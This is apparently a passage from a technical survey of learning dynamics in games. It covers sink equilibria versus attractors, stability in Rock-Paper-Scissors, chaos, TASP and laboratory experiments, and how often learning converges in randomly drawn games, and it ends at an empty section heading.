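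An attractor of the replicator dynamics is a minimal set of mixed profiles that attracts all nearby play, including play that starts with some actions at probability zero. Biggar and Shames proved in 2023 that every attractor contains a sink equilibrium, so a finite game has finitely many attractors. They conjectured that attractors and sink equilibria correspond one to one, and that each attractor consists exactly of the mixed profiles that give positive probability only to profiles in its sink equilibrium. Both conjectures hold in potential games and two-player zero-sum games.

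Biggar and Papadimitriou (2025) disproved both in *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games*. An arrow describes one player switching while the others stay put, but learners all move at once. Suppose that in part of a larger game two players choose up or down, and each earns 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. A sink equilibrium could contain (up, up) and both profiles where the players differ, but not (down, down). Each single switch from (up, up) stays inside the set. But if both learners start by playing up with the same probability, close to 1, they move towards down together until each plays it half the time. At that point, (down, down) has probability ¼. An attractor that contains (up, up) must include this mixture, so it is larger than the sink equilibrium. Biggar and Papadimitriou call (up, up) a local source, meaning a point of the sink equilibrium from which nearby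 play escapes.

Two sink equilibria can even share one attractor. In a three-player example, the crucial part of the game gives every player 1 if an odd number of them choose up and 0 otherwise. From all down, any single switch leads to a profile where exactly one player is up. Nobody there wants to switch, so no path of arrows leads from all down to all up. Now let all three choose up with the same probability $w$. The replicator dynamics become

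$$\dot w=w(1-w)(1-2w)^2,$$

which is never negative. Play that starts near all down rises towards $w=\frac12$, and play that starts just above $\frac12$ continues to all up. Any attractor containing all down must therefore contain all up as well. The rest of the game places the two profiles in different sink equilibria. Biggar and Papadimitriou also construct a two-player counterexample, which links several such paths.

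### Using the sizes of payoffs

Whether a sink equilibrium attracts play can thus depend on how much players gain, and not just on which switches they prefer. For a pure profile $\beta$ inside the set and a profile $\alpha$ outside it, let

$$\Phi(\beta,\alpha)=\sum_i\big[u_i(\alpha_i,\beta_{-i})-u_i(\beta)\big]$$

be the sum of what each player would gain at $\beta$ by switching alone to her action in $\alpha$. Under the replicator dynamics, the probability of a profile $\alpha$ is a product of the players' probabilities, and it grows at a relative rate equal to the average of $\Phi(\beta,\alpha)$ over the profiles $\beta$ currently in play. In the first of the counterexamples above, $\Phi$ from (up, up) to (down, down) is 2, so play leaks out.

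Biggar and Papadimitriou gave a simple sufficient condition for the mixtures on the sink equilibrium of a two-player game to form an attractor. In every two-by-two block of the payoff table with exactly three profiles in the sink equilibrium, $\Phi$ from the corner opposite the one profile outside the equilibrium must not be positive. Two-player zero-sum games meet this condition, as do cycles whose arrows all carry equal gains, such as Shapley's.

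Abbadi and colleagues extended the approach to any number of players in August 2026. If no arrow leaves a set of profiles and $\Phi(\beta,\alpha)\le0$ for every $\beta$ inside and $\alpha$ outside, then the mixtures supported on the set attract nearby play under the replicator dynamics. If the inequalities are strict, the same holds for other steep regularisers that meet mild smoothness conditions. In Shapley's game, $\Phi$ from (B, C) to (A, A) is zero because Row would lose 1 and Column would gain 1. No other pair gives a positive value, so the cycle meets the condition for the replicator dynamics but not the strict condition for other regularisers.

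The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Abbadi and colleagues show that the arrows alone determine stability when a set consists of all combinations of some subset of each player's actions. If no arrow leaves such a set, it attracts nearby play under every regulariser they consider, steep or not, whatever the sizes of the payoffs. For sets of any shape, they prove that a set can be stable only if no player can strictly gain by switching from a pure profile in the set to one outside it.

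They also found a three-player game with two actions each in which the arrows are misleading. Seven of its eight profiles form the only sink equilibrium, yet play that starts arbitrarily close to it can move away. When player 3 chooses top, the other two play a version of Matching Pennies, with front or back for player 1 and left or right for player 2. Switching to bottom would earn player 3 10 more at (front, left), nothing more at (front, right), and 1 less if player 1 chooses back. If both opponents mix evenly, she gains $\frac{10}{4}-\frac12=2$ on average. But when she moves to bottom while they are still mixing, the eighth profile, (back, left, bottom), which is outside the sink equilibrium, also gains probability. The opponents stay close to an even mixture long enough for this to happen because their Matching Pennies dynamics neither attract them to it nor repel them from it. The escape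 happens under every regulariser that Abbadi and colleagues consider. The smallest attractor in this game does not correspond to any set of pure profiles.

Biggar and Papadimitriou conjectured that every sink equilibrium that fails to attract play contains a local source. In this game, the even mixture with player 3 on top is a local source, so the game is consistent with the conjecture. However, it disproves a stronger version that requires a *pure* local source.

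A sink equilibrium can also be too large to be a useful prediction. Suppose Column in Matching Pennies has a second version of tails that always gives her a slightly lower payoff than the first. Starting from heads against heads, she gains by switching to either version, so arrows connect all six profiles and the only sink equilibrium is the whole game. The whole game is also the only attractor, because under the replicator dynamics the better version stays at zero probability if it starts there. But the inferior version dies out from any start in which Column uses all her actions.

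## Rock-Paper-Scissors: inward spirals, outward spirals, chaos and laboratory play

In Rock-Paper-Scissors, paper beats rock, scissors beats paper and rock beats scissors. Suppose a win earns $w$, a loss costs $\ell$ and a tie earns nothing. A player's payoffs are then:

| | Opponent plays rock | Opponent plays paper | Opponent plays scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | $-\ell$ | $w$ |
| Paper | $w$ | 0 | $-\ell$ |
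| Scissors | $-\ell$ | $w$ | 0 |

In the children's game, $w=\ell$. For any positive $w$ and $\ell$, the only equilibrium is to play each action a third of the time. But $w$ and $\ell$ do affect learning, and their effect depends on whether one population plays against itself or two players learn separately.

### One population playing against itself

Let $r$, $p$ and $s$ be the shares of a population that play rock, paper and scissors. Under the replicator dynamics, the logarithm of each share grows at a rate equal to that action's payoff minus the average payoff. The three actions' payoffs always add up to $w-\ell$, because any opponent beats one action, ties with one and loses to one. The average payoff is $(w-\ell)(rp+ps+sr)$, because every meeting of two different actions produces one win and one loss. Adding the three growth rates gives

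$$\frac{d}{dt}\log(rps)=(w-\ell)\big[1-3(rp+ps+sr)\big]=\frac{w-\ell}{2}\big[(r-p)^2+(p-s)^2+(s-r)^2\big].$$

The product $rps$ is largest at the equilibrium. If a win adds more to the payoff than a loss subtracts ($w>\ell$), the product rises from every interior starting point and the population spirals inward to equal shares. If $w=\ell$, the product is constant and the population follows a closed loop. If $w<\ell$, the product falls to zero and the population spirals out to the edge.

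Hoffman, Suetens and colleagues (2015) explain the intuition in *An experimental investigation of evolutionary dynamics in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*. A group that leans towards one action ties more often than the rest, and wins and loses less often. When $w>\ell$, having fewer wins lowers the group's payoff more than having fewer losses raises it, so the group does worse than the population and shrinks.

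Close to the equilibrium, the speed of the spiral follows from the eigenvalues of the linearised equation,

$$\frac{\ell-w}{6}\pm i\,\frac{w+\ell}{2\sqrt3}.$$

With $w=2$ and $\ell=1$, each lap takes about 7.3 units of time and shrinks the distance from equilibrium to 30% of its previous value. With the two values swapped, a lap takes the same time but multiplies the distance by 3.4. As the population spirals outward, it spends longer and longer near each corner. While almost everyone plays rock, paper's share grows at the rate $w$ and scissors' share shrinks at the rate $\ell$. Scissors recovers at the rate $w$ only once paper has taken over, so each stay near a corner is $\ell/w$ times as long as the one before.

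### Two separate learners

The inward spiral seems to conflict with the theorem that no mixed equilibrium is asymptotically stable under regularised learning. But the theorem is about separate players. Suppose two logit learners face the payoffs above, and let $a$ and $b$ be the deviations of their mixed strategies from equal probabilities. To first order,

$$\dot a=Mb,\qquad \dot b=Ma,$$

where $M$ is the matrix with the eigenvalues given above. Hence

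$$\frac{d}{dt}(a+b)=M(a+b),\qquad \frac{d}{dt}(a-b)=-M(a-b).$$

If $w>\ell$, the sum of the two players' deviations spirals inward and their difference spirals outward at the same rate. Players who start with identical strategies remain identical and behave like a single population, so they converge. But with $w=2$ and $\ell=1$, an initial difference of 0.001 between their strategies grows to about 0.13 in four laps. If $w<\ell$, the difference shrinks and the sum grows. The equilibrium is unstable in both cases. The sum and difference both keep circling only when $w=\ell$.

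The same contrast appears when we follow a cloud of starting points in the space of log-ratios between shares. The cloud's area changes at the relative rate $(\ell-w)(rp+ps+sr)$ for a single population, but its volume stays constant for two learners.

Laboratory play also depends on how players are matched. In Hawk-Dove, each player does best to yield against a fighter and to fight against someone who yields. The game has one symmetric mixed equilibrium and two pure ones in which one side always yields. Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, had people play it in continuous time for 120 seconds per period. When everyone belonged to one population, play came close to the mixed equilibrium. When the same people were split into two populations that played each other, they moved towards a pure equilibrium, although this left one side much worse off.

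### Chaos in the zero-sum game

Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, changed the payoffs for a tie. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1, while a tie gives the first player $\epsilon_x$ and the second $\epsilon_y$, both between −1 and 1. In their example, two broadcasters compete for the same time slot, and viewers prefer sport to news, news to drama and drama to sport. If both show the same kind of programme, the one with the better programmes gains viewers.

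When $\epsilon_x=-\epsilon_y=\epsilon$, the game is zero-sum and has an interior equilibrium. Almost every path is therefore recurrent and stays on a three-dimensional surface, which has enough dimensions for chaos to be possible. Physicists call this Hamiltonian chaos, after the equations for frictionless motion. Whether a path is regular or chaotic depends on where it starts.

To distinguish regular paths from chaotic ones, Sato and colleagues marked the points where each simulated path crosses a fixed surface. A regular path winds around a torus, or doughnut-shaped surface, so its points trace a curve, while a chaotic path's points scatter over a region. At $\epsilon=0$, all the simulated paths were regular. As $\epsilon$ increased to 0.5, some tori broke up, leaving chaotic paths finely interwoven with regular ones.

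They also computed Lyapunov exponents, the average exponential rates at which nearby paths separate. A positive largest exponent indicates chaos. In the runs below, the second player starts with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 for rock, paper and scissors. The first player starts with probability 0.5 for rock and the probability for paper shown at the top.

| Largest exponent | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
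|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\epsilon=0$ | 0.0010 | 0.0014 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| $\epsilon=0.25$ | 0.0490 | 0.0353 | 0.0166 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| $\epsilon=0.5$ | 0.0616 | 0.0350 | 0.0281 | 0.0121 | 0.0002 |

The first row shows roughly how large the numerical error is, since all the exponents should be zero there. The structure of the equations also requires the middle two of the four exponents to be zero in every run, and their computed values never exceed 0.0006 in size. The positive exponents are therefore well above the error. With an exponent of 0.0616, a small difference between two paths doubles about every 11 units of time. With $\epsilon=0.5$, moving the first player's initial probability of paper from 0.04 to 0.05 turns a chaotic path into a regular one.

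Despite this chaos, the players' average payoff in the long run equals the equilibrium payoff on every path. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* contrasts this with chaos among players whose interests largely coincide, where average performance falls below the equilibrium level.

Sato and colleagues argue that chaos may be necessary for intelligent players to stay away from equilibrium. If an opponent's learning followed a regular path, a player could extrapolate it and profit, but chaotic learning is hard to predict. They conjecture that sufficiently sophisticated learners end up either at equilibrium or in chaos. Their simulations do not test this, since logit learners never try to extrapolate, and many of the simulated paths stay regular indefinitely.

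Ordinary Rock-Paper-Scissors ($\epsilon=0$) can also become chaotic with more players. Griffin, Semonsen and Belmonte (2020), in *Generalized Hamiltonian Dynamics and Chaos in Evolutionary Games on Networks*, find no chaos for one population or two players, but find it when three players each play both of the others.

### Other tie payoffs, forgetting and mistakes

When $\epsilon_x+\epsilon_y$ is not zero, Sato and colleagues find that play moves out to the boundary and passes from one pure profile to the next. If the sum is negative, as with $\epsilon_x=-0.1$ and $\epsilon_y=0.05$, the time spent near each profile grows steadily, in proportion to the total time elapsed. If the sum is positive, as with $\epsilon_x=0.1$ and $\epsilon_y=-0.05$, that time still grows on average but varies irregularly.

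Fictitious play helps to explain why the sign matters. Suppose both players get $\epsilon$ for a tie and the loser always switches to the action that beats the opponent's. If $T_n$ is the time spent at the $n$th profile, adding up the scores gives

$$2T_{n+3}=(1-\epsilon)T_{n+2}-(1+\epsilon)T_{n+1}+2T_n.$$

At $\epsilon=-1$, where a tie is as bad as a loss, the game is another version of Shapley's game, and each stay is eventually about 47% longer than the last. At $\epsilon=-0.1$, the increase is only about 4%. For small positive $\epsilon$, the growing solutions oscillate and would eventually require a stay of negative length, so play cannot follow this order forever. *Cyclic dominance in a two-person Rock-Scissors-Paper game* (2016) describes other routes along the boundary, including one in which one player always switches to a best response while the other moves first from a loss to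 a tie and then to a win.

Forgetting makes attractors possible because it shrinks volumes in state space. In *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems*, Sato and Crutchfield (2002) set $\epsilon_x=0.5$ and let both players discount their scores at a rate of 0.01. Their simulations approach a limit cycle at $\epsilon_y=0.025$ and a chaotic attractor at $\epsilon_y=-0.365$. When the game is close to zero-sum, play can settle at the equilibrium.

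Random mistakes in learning can also stabilize or destabilize play. Chakraborty, Agarwal and Chakraborty (2023), in *Replicator-mutator dynamics of Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, find limit cycles and chaos in some versions of the game, but also cases where mistakes suppress chaos and lead play to a Nash equilibrium.

### TASP: a prediction for unstable games

Theory may still predict average play when an equilibrium is unstable. In *Learning in Games with Unstable Equilibria*, Benaïm, Hofbauer and Hopkins (2009) propose the time average of the Shapley polygon (TASP) as the prediction. They consider a single population that follows the best-response dynamics, moving straight towards whichever action is currently best. In unstable versions of Rock-Paper-Scissors, the population approaches a triangular loop, the Shapley polygon, and the TASP is the population's average position over one circuit.

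Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2013), in *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, tested this prediction with the following payoffs.

| | Unstable game: against rock, paper, scissors | Stable game: against rock, paper, scissors |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 60, 0, 66 | 36, 24, 66 |
| Paper | 72, 60, 30 | 96, 36, 30 |
| Scissors | 0, 72, 60 | 24, 96, 36 |

Both games have the same equilibrium, which gives rock, paper and scissors probabilities of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 and has an expected payoff of 48. The payoff for a tie is 60 in the first game and 36 in the second. Under the best-response dynamics, a Rock-Paper-Scissors equilibrium is unstable if its payoff is lower than that of a tie and stable if it is higher, so the equilibrium is unstable in the first game and stable in the second.

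To see why, we can subtract the tie payoff from every entry, so that a tie is worth zero. While the population moves towards an action, that action meets itself more and more often, and its payoff shrinks towards zero like $e^{-t}$. The best available payoff therefore always tends towards the tie payoff and cannot stay at a lower equilibrium level once play has left the equilibrium.

On the triangle for the unstable game, rock's share runs from 0.018 to 0.694, paper's from 0.028 to 0.781 and scissors' from 0.063 to 0.893. When an action is the best response, the share of everyone else decays exponentially, so the three legs last

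$$\log\frac{0.982}{0.306}\approx1.17,\qquad \log\frac{0.972}{0.219}\approx1.49,\qquad \log\frac{0.937}{0.107}\approx2.17.$$

Dividing by their total gives a TASP of about 0.24, 0.31 and 0.45. The population earns about 51.1 on average over the cycle, compared with 48 at equilibrium.

The averages converge only if players give more weight to recent rounds. With equal weights, the averages keep swinging, as in Shapley's game. If an observation loses a fixed fraction of its weight each round, the cycles keep a steady length. Benaïm and colleagues prove that average play then approaches the time average of the Shapley polygon (TASP) as forgetting and randomness in choice both become small. In many games the TASP lies near the mixed equilibrium, which may explain why earlier price-setting experiments found average prices close to equilibrium even though prices kept cycling.

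The two predictions differ widely in a game with a fourth action, Dumb, which is never a best response to a pure strategy. In one example, the equilibrium gives Dumb a probability of 85% and the TASP gives it zero. In *Testing the TASP*, Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2009) had groups of 12 people play a similar game, in which the equilibrium uses Dumb half the time. With high stakes and unstable payoffs, the TASP described average play slightly better than the equilibrium did, but the data were noisy and the paper reported no cycles. Wang (2013), in *Cyclic motions in Dekel-Scotchmer Game Experiments*, reanalysed the data by measuring rotation from one round to the next and found persistent cycles.

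### An experiment in continuous time

In the 2013 experiment, groups of eight students played against the group's average mixture for three minutes at a time. Each student saw a triangle of possible mixtures, coloured to show what every mixture would earn at that moment, and clicked on one to choose it. The student's mixture took ten seconds to move from one corner to another in the "slow" treatment and changed immediately in the "instant" treatment. In two discrete treatments, everyone chose simultaneously in 20 rounds of nine seconds. One allowed any mixture, and the other allowed only pure actions. A second unstable game reversed the order of best responses, so cycles there should run the other way.

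To measure cycling, Cason and colleagues drew a line from the equilibrium to the edge of the triangle and counted how often the group's average mixture crossed it in each direction. Their rotation index is the number of anticlockwise crossings minus the number of clockwise ones, divided by the total. The table gives the index and the mean squared distance from equilibrium, as listed in Kevin He's 2014 seminar on *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*.

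| Treatment | Rotation, stable game | Rotation, unstable game | Squared distance, stable game | Squared distance, unstable game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous, slow | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.014 | 0.044 |
| Continuous, instant | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.039 | 0.112 |
| Discrete, any mixture | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.048 | 0.089 |
| Discrete, pure actions | −0.04 | 0.68 | 0.093 | 0.129 |

Cycles were clearest in the slow treatment. In the unstable game, the average group crossed the line 8.3 times anticlockwise and never clockwise. In the reversed game, the index was −0.94. In every treatment, play was further from equilibrium in the unstable game than in the stable one.

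Contrary to the theory, the cycles in the stable game did not die out. They usually became smaller with experience, but even in later periods the groups stayed about 0.1 away from equilibrium. Cason and colleagues suggest that people adjusted in steps that were too large. In their model, the population moves a fraction $\sigma$ of the way towards a logit response in each round. If the logit formula multiplies payoffs by 0.2, a small deviation from the stable equilibrium changes each round by the factor

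$$1-2.2\,\sigma\pm3.12\,\sigma i.$$

This complex number has magnitude below 1 only if $\sigma$ is below about 0.3. If players respond more sharply, with payoffs multiplied by 0.5, the limit falls to about 0.1. The explanation fits the smaller cycles in the slow treatment, but Cason and colleagues worked it out after collecting the data.

Average play was fairly close to the Nash equilibrium in all treatments, but the TASP usually predicted it better in the unstable games. Statistical tests rejected the equilibrium frequencies in all five unstable treatments and the TASP frequencies in two. In the reversed game, average play was 0.303, 0.240 and 0.457, close to the TASP of 0.31, 0.24 and 0.45. But in the slow treatment of the first unstable game, where conditions matched the theory best, average play was 0.228, 0.281 and 0.491, slightly closer to the equilibrium than to the TASP. Average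 payoffs in the unstable treatments ranged from 48.8 to 50.7, above the equilibrium payoff of 48 and below the 51.1 predicted for the cycle.

He points out that the coloured triangle may have encouraged people to play a best response to the current mixture, as the theory assumes. He also reports the criticism that the rotation index depends on where the line starts. Moving that point can make the cycles in the stable game's discrete treatments statistically significant too.

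### Cycles in discrete rounds

Two larger experiments used neither continuous time nor the coloured triangle. In both, the payoffs were 0 for a loss, 1 for a tie and $a$ for a win, so the equilibrium is unstable for $a<2$ and stable for $a>2$.

Hoffman and colleagues had 30 groups of 12 people play 100 rounds against everyone in their group. They measured a group's distance from an even split as the number of people who would have to change their action for each action to have four players. If everyone chose uniformly at random, a group's average distance over the 100 rounds would have a 95% chance of falling between 1.70 and 2.11. At $a=1.1$, nine of ten groups were above this range. At $a=2$ and $a=4$, 19 of 20 were inside it and one was below. The distance was still greater at $a=1.1$ in the last 50 rounds, so early play alone does not explain it.

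Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014), in *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, randomly paired players within 60 groups of six for 300 rounds and told them only what had happened in their own match. They varied $a$ from 1.1 to 100. At every value, groups cycled from rock to paper to scissors, with an average cycle taking 32 to 56 rounds, and the frequency did not differ significantly between stable and unstable games. The cycles were hard to see in individual behaviour, since people played rock 36% of the time, paper 33% and scissors 32%.

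### Which learning rules fit the data

These results are evidence against people randomising independently at the equilibrium probabilities, because such play would produce no steady rotation. They are less useful for choosing between learning rules, because the replicator dynamics, the best-response dynamics and several reinforcement models all predict that the equilibrium attracts play when wins matter more than losses and repels it when losses matter more.

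The observed cycles were too small to fit some simple versions of the dynamics. In the unstable games, the replicator dynamics predict cycles that expand to the edge, and exact best responses predict a mean squared distance of 0.187. All the observed distances were smaller. Noisy best responses can reproduce them, but only because the noise level and step size are adjustable.

There is also evidence against a memory that weights all rounds equally, which would make players adjust more and more slowly. Wang and colleagues found slightly faster cycling in the second half of their sessions than in the first.

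However, their data fit a rule without scores, in which a player repeats or changes her action with fixed probabilities that depend only on whether she has just won, tied or lost. Winners tended to repeat their action, and for $a\ge2$ losers tended to switch to the action that would have beaten their opponent. When Wang and colleagues put the measured probabilities into this model, it predicted 0.017 to 0.035 cycles per round, compared with 0.018 to 0.031 in the experiment. A model in which each player's choice depends only on her own previous action predicted almost no cycling. The first model's probabilities came from the same experiment, so its agreement with the data shows that these responses are enough to generate the cycles, but doesn't explain why people respond this way.

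The rule people follow may also depend on what they can see. When Hoffman and colleagues showed players their own payoff and the group average, players were 14 percentage points more likely to repeat an action that had earned above the average than one that had earned below it. When players instead saw how often others had chosen each action, their choices showed a clearer pattern when described as responses to the most common action than when described as rock, paper or scissors.

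More detailed measurements may distinguish between the models better. *Testability of evolutionary game dynamics based on experimental economics data* (2016) compares the speed and rotation of play in different parts of the triangle with the predictions of various learning models.

None of these experiments tests for the chaos that Sato and colleagues found, because all of them match players within a single population. An earlier experiment by Engle-Warnick and Hopkins used fixed pairs of players. Cason and colleagues report that it found cycles in both a zero-sum and an unstable version of the game, with some evidence that the cycles were stronger in the unstable version.

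## Randomly drawn games: how often learning converges

A few well-chosen games can show that learning may settle, cycle or become chaotic, but not how common each outcome is. Researchers can estimate this by drawing payoffs at random, letting simulated players learn the resulting games, and counting how often they settle. The counts depend on the distribution of payoffs and on the learning rule.

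### Correlation, memory and intensity of choice

In *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, Galla and Farmer (2011) simulated two players with 50 actions each. For every combination of actions, they drew a payoff for each player from a normal distribution, then kept the payoffs fixed while the players learned. Payoffs for different combinations are independent, but the players' payoffs for the same combination have correlation $\Gamma$. The game is zero-sum at $\Gamma=-1$, and the players' payoffs are independent at $\Gamma=0$ and identical at $\Gamma=1$.

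The players use logit learning with discounted scores. If single payoffs have mean 0 and variance 1 and each player has $N$ actions, the rule is

$$y_a(t+1)=(1-\alpha)\,y_a(t)+v_a(x(t)),\qquad x_a(t)=\frac{e^{\beta\sqrt N\,y_a(t)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta\sqrt N\,y_b(t)}}.$$

The parameter $\alpha$ is the memory loss, with players forgetting nothing at $\alpha=0$ and remembering only the latest round at $\alpha=1$. The intensity of choice $\beta$ determines how strongly they favour actions with high scores. Against an opponent who spreads her play over $N$ actions, expected payoffs differ by only about $1/\sqrt N$, and the factor $\sqrt N$ compensates for this. When $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both small, the process approaches continuous time and only the ratio $\alpha/\beta$ matters.

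Galla and Farmer's preprint covers $\Gamma\le0$. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Farmer and Galla, 2018) also describes positive correlations.

| Payoffs | Short memory (large $\alpha/\beta$) | Long memory (small $\alpha/\beta$) |
|---|---|---|
| Negatively correlated | One fixed point | Mostly chaos |
| Nearly uncorrelated | One fixed point | Limit cycles and chaos |
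| Positively correlated | One fixed point | Many fixed points; the start decides which one play reaches |

Two-player zero-sum games are an exception, because any discounting makes play settle there in continuous time.

In the chaotic region, an action can be very likely for a while and then have its probability fall to as low as $10^{-72}$. Galla and Farmer also estimated the dimension of the attractors, which measures how many independent quantities are needed to describe the motion. It was highest for long memories and $\Gamma\approx-0.6$, for reasons they do not understand. They argue that a player could not forecast such motion from any realistic amount of past data, and conjecture that some games are unlearnable by any rule. Their simulations cannot establish the conjecture because they use only one family of rules.

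### Where the boundary comes from

For uncorrelated payoffs, a short calculation gives the boundary of the stable region. Multiplying each of a player's probabilities by $N$ makes their average 1. Let $q$ be the average of the squares of these rescaled probabilities. More uneven play gives a larger $q$. In a large game, the opponent's expected payoffs, multiplied by $\sqrt N$, vary across actions like draws from a normal distribution with variance $q$.

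At a fixed point, the logarithm of each action's probability equals $\beta/\alpha$ times this rescaled payoff, plus a constant. The opponent's rescaled probabilities therefore have a lognormal distribution with mean 1 and average square $e^{(\beta/\alpha)^2q}$. If both players are equally uneven,

$$q=e^{(\beta/\alpha)^2q}.$$

When one player's play becomes more uneven, the other player's payoffs become more uneven, and so does that player's own play. This feedback settles only if the equation has a solution, which requires $\alpha/\beta\ge\sqrt e$, or about 1.65. Sanders and colleagues show that the fixed point with the smaller $q$ is then stable.

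The fixed points in the stable region are logit equilibria and can be far from Nash equilibria. At the boundary, $q=e$. With 50 actions, the same formulas imply that a player earns about 0.23 per round, whereas her best action would earn about 0.52.

Galla and Farmer report that pooled data from laboratory games suggest a ratio of about 0.03, which would put many games in the chaotic region. But the laboratory games had few actions, and the estimates varied a lot from game to game.

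### More players

With $p$ players, the same calculation puts the boundary for uncorrelated payoffs at

$$\frac{\alpha}{\beta}=\sqrt{e\,(p-1)},$$

which is 2.3 for three players and 3.3 for five. Sanders and colleagues find that the unstable region grows without limit as players are added and payoffs are negatively correlated. Even zero-sum games can become chaotic with three or more players when memory loss is weak.

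This result depends on how the intensity of choice scales with the size of the game. Sanders and colleagues multiply $\beta$ by $\sqrt{N^{p-1}}$ instead of $\sqrt N$, because averaging over more opponents makes expected payoffs more alike. Without this factor, the boundary for ten actions per player would fall from 0.52 with two players to 0.23 with three and 0.03 with five. Extra players therefore destabilise learning only if everyone also becomes much more sensitive to small payoff differences. If their sensitivity stayed the same, players would choose almost at random and their strategies would settle.

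Simulations with many players are limited to few actions per player, since ten players with ten actions each already require $10^{11}$ payoffs. Sanders and colleagues used 50 actions per player in two-player games, 12 with three players, 6 with four and 4 with five. The calculated boundary fits the simulations well for two players but overstates the unstable region for five.

### Best-reply cycles

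A simpler way to predict whether learning will converge uses only the players' best replies. In *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2019) let two players take turns, each choosing the best reply to the other's last action. Play must end either at a pure equilibrium or in a best-reply cycle, a closed loop in the preference graph that uses only best replies.

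The table shows the best replies in one of their examples. A 1 marks an action that is a best reply to the opponent's action, with Row's entry first.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Row 2 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Row 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Row 4 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Row plays 1, Column replies with 2. Row then switches to 2, Column to 1, and Row back to 1, which completes a cycle. The players can also settle at (3, 3), a pure equilibrium. From (3, 2), they enter the cycle if Row moves next and reach the equilibrium if Column does.

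Let $C$ be the number of actions per player that belong to cycles, and $n_1$ the number of pure equilibria. The share of best-reply cycles is

$$F=\frac{C}{C+n_1},$$

which is 2/3 in the example. The path of replies depends only on the action that the next player answers, so there are eight possible starts, and five of them lead to the cycle. Pangallo and colleagues prove that the fraction of starts leading to cycles equals $F$ exactly when one averages over all games with the same number of pure equilibria and the same number of cycles of each length.

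### How well cycles predict learning

Pangallo and colleagues then tested whether $F$ predicts the behaviour of learners who do not simply best-respond to their opponent's last action. They drew 1,000 games with 20 actions per player and uncorrelated payoffs, and in each game ran six learning rules from 100 starting points.

| Rule | How players learn | When a run counts as settled |
|---|---|---|
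| Bush–Mosteller reinforcement | Repeat actions that earn more than an adjustable aspiration level | Over the last 1,000 of 5,000 rounds, probabilities have an average standard deviation of at most 0.01 |
| Fictitious play | Best response to average past play | The same test, applied to average play |
| Replicator dynamics, two populations | Above-average actions grow | In the last fifth of the run, each player's most likely action keeps gaining and all others keep losing |
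| Experience-weighted attraction | Logit learning with discounted scores | Average squared changes in log-probabilities are at most 0.01 over the last 100 of 500 rounds |
| The same with noise | Players see one sampled action at a time | Play stays within 0.02 of a fixed point for at least 90% of the last 1,000 of 5,000 rounds |
| Level-2 learning | Respond to the opponent's predicted next strategy | As for experience-weighted attraction |

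For the first two rules, the test ignores actions with an average probability of 5% or less.

The share of cycles, $F$, explained between 78% and 87% of the variation in how often each rule failed to settle. These figures describe averages over groups of games with the same best-reply structure, so they overstate how well $F$ predicts a single game. On average, two rules settled in the same cases only about 60% of the time.

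Even in games with one pure equilibrium and no best-reply cycle, about 35% of runs typically failed to settle. In one three-action example, a replicator path reaches a point where Row earns 0.25. She would earn 1.60 by switching to her third action and 0.29 by switching to her first. But past losses have reduced the third action's probability to about $10^{-53}$, so the first takes over before the third can recover, and play stays on a cycle of replies that improve the player's payoff but are not best replies.

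Near-ties can have the opposite effect. In the full payoffs behind the four-action example, Column's best reply to Row 2 earns 16, and another action earns 15. In a 2018 preprint, Pangallo and colleagues point out that a learner might choose the slightly worse action and so escape to the pure equilibrium. When they replaced the payoffs with zeros and ones, as in the table, the share of cycles explained at least 98% of the variation for every rule except fictitious play. Fictitious play often converges to mixed equilibria, which best replies alone can never reach.

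### Counting cycles in large games

For uncorrelated payoffs, the chance of reaching a pure equilibrium by alternating best replies is easy to estimate. Each reply is equally likely to be any of the player's $N$ actions. Once play is under way, a new reply has a chance of $1/N$ of repeating the player's own previous action, which means that play has reached a pure equilibrium. It also has a growing chance of hitting an older action, which closes a cycle. The path is still running after $m$ replies with probability of about $e^{-m^2/4N}$, so it lasts about $\sqrt{\pi N}$ replies on average. The chance of ending at a pure equilibrium is therefore about

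$$\frac{\sqrt{\pi N}}{N}=\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{N}}.$$

At $N=30$, the exact chance of convergence is 30%, in line with the average cycle share of 0.70 that Pangallo and colleagues calculate. At $N=1{,}000$, the chance is below 6%, although about 63% of random games of that size have a pure equilibrium.

Learning converges less often in more competitive games. At $\Gamma=-0.7$, the rules other than fictitious play did not converge in about 70% of runs with four actions, and in nearly all runs with eight or more. At $\Gamma=0.7$, they almost always converged, whatever the number of actions.

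*Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* (Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang, 2026) collects exact results for several types of random game. The last column of the table gives the expected number of cycles in which each player moves $\ell$ times, for fixed $\ell \geq 2$ and large $N$.

| Type of game | Expected pure equilibria, $N=10$ | Expected cycles of length $\ell$ |
|---|---|---|
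| Uncorrelated payoffs | 1 | $1/\ell$ |
| Zero-sum | 0.0001 | $1/\ell$ |
| Symmetric | 1.9 | $1/\ell$ if $\ell$ is even, $2/\ell$ if odd |
| Identical payoffs | 5.3 | 0 |

Best-reply dynamics fail to converge in randomly drawn zero-sum games because these games hardly ever have a pure equilibrium. They have no more short cycles than games with uncorrelated payoffs.

### Zero-sum games and the size of the steps

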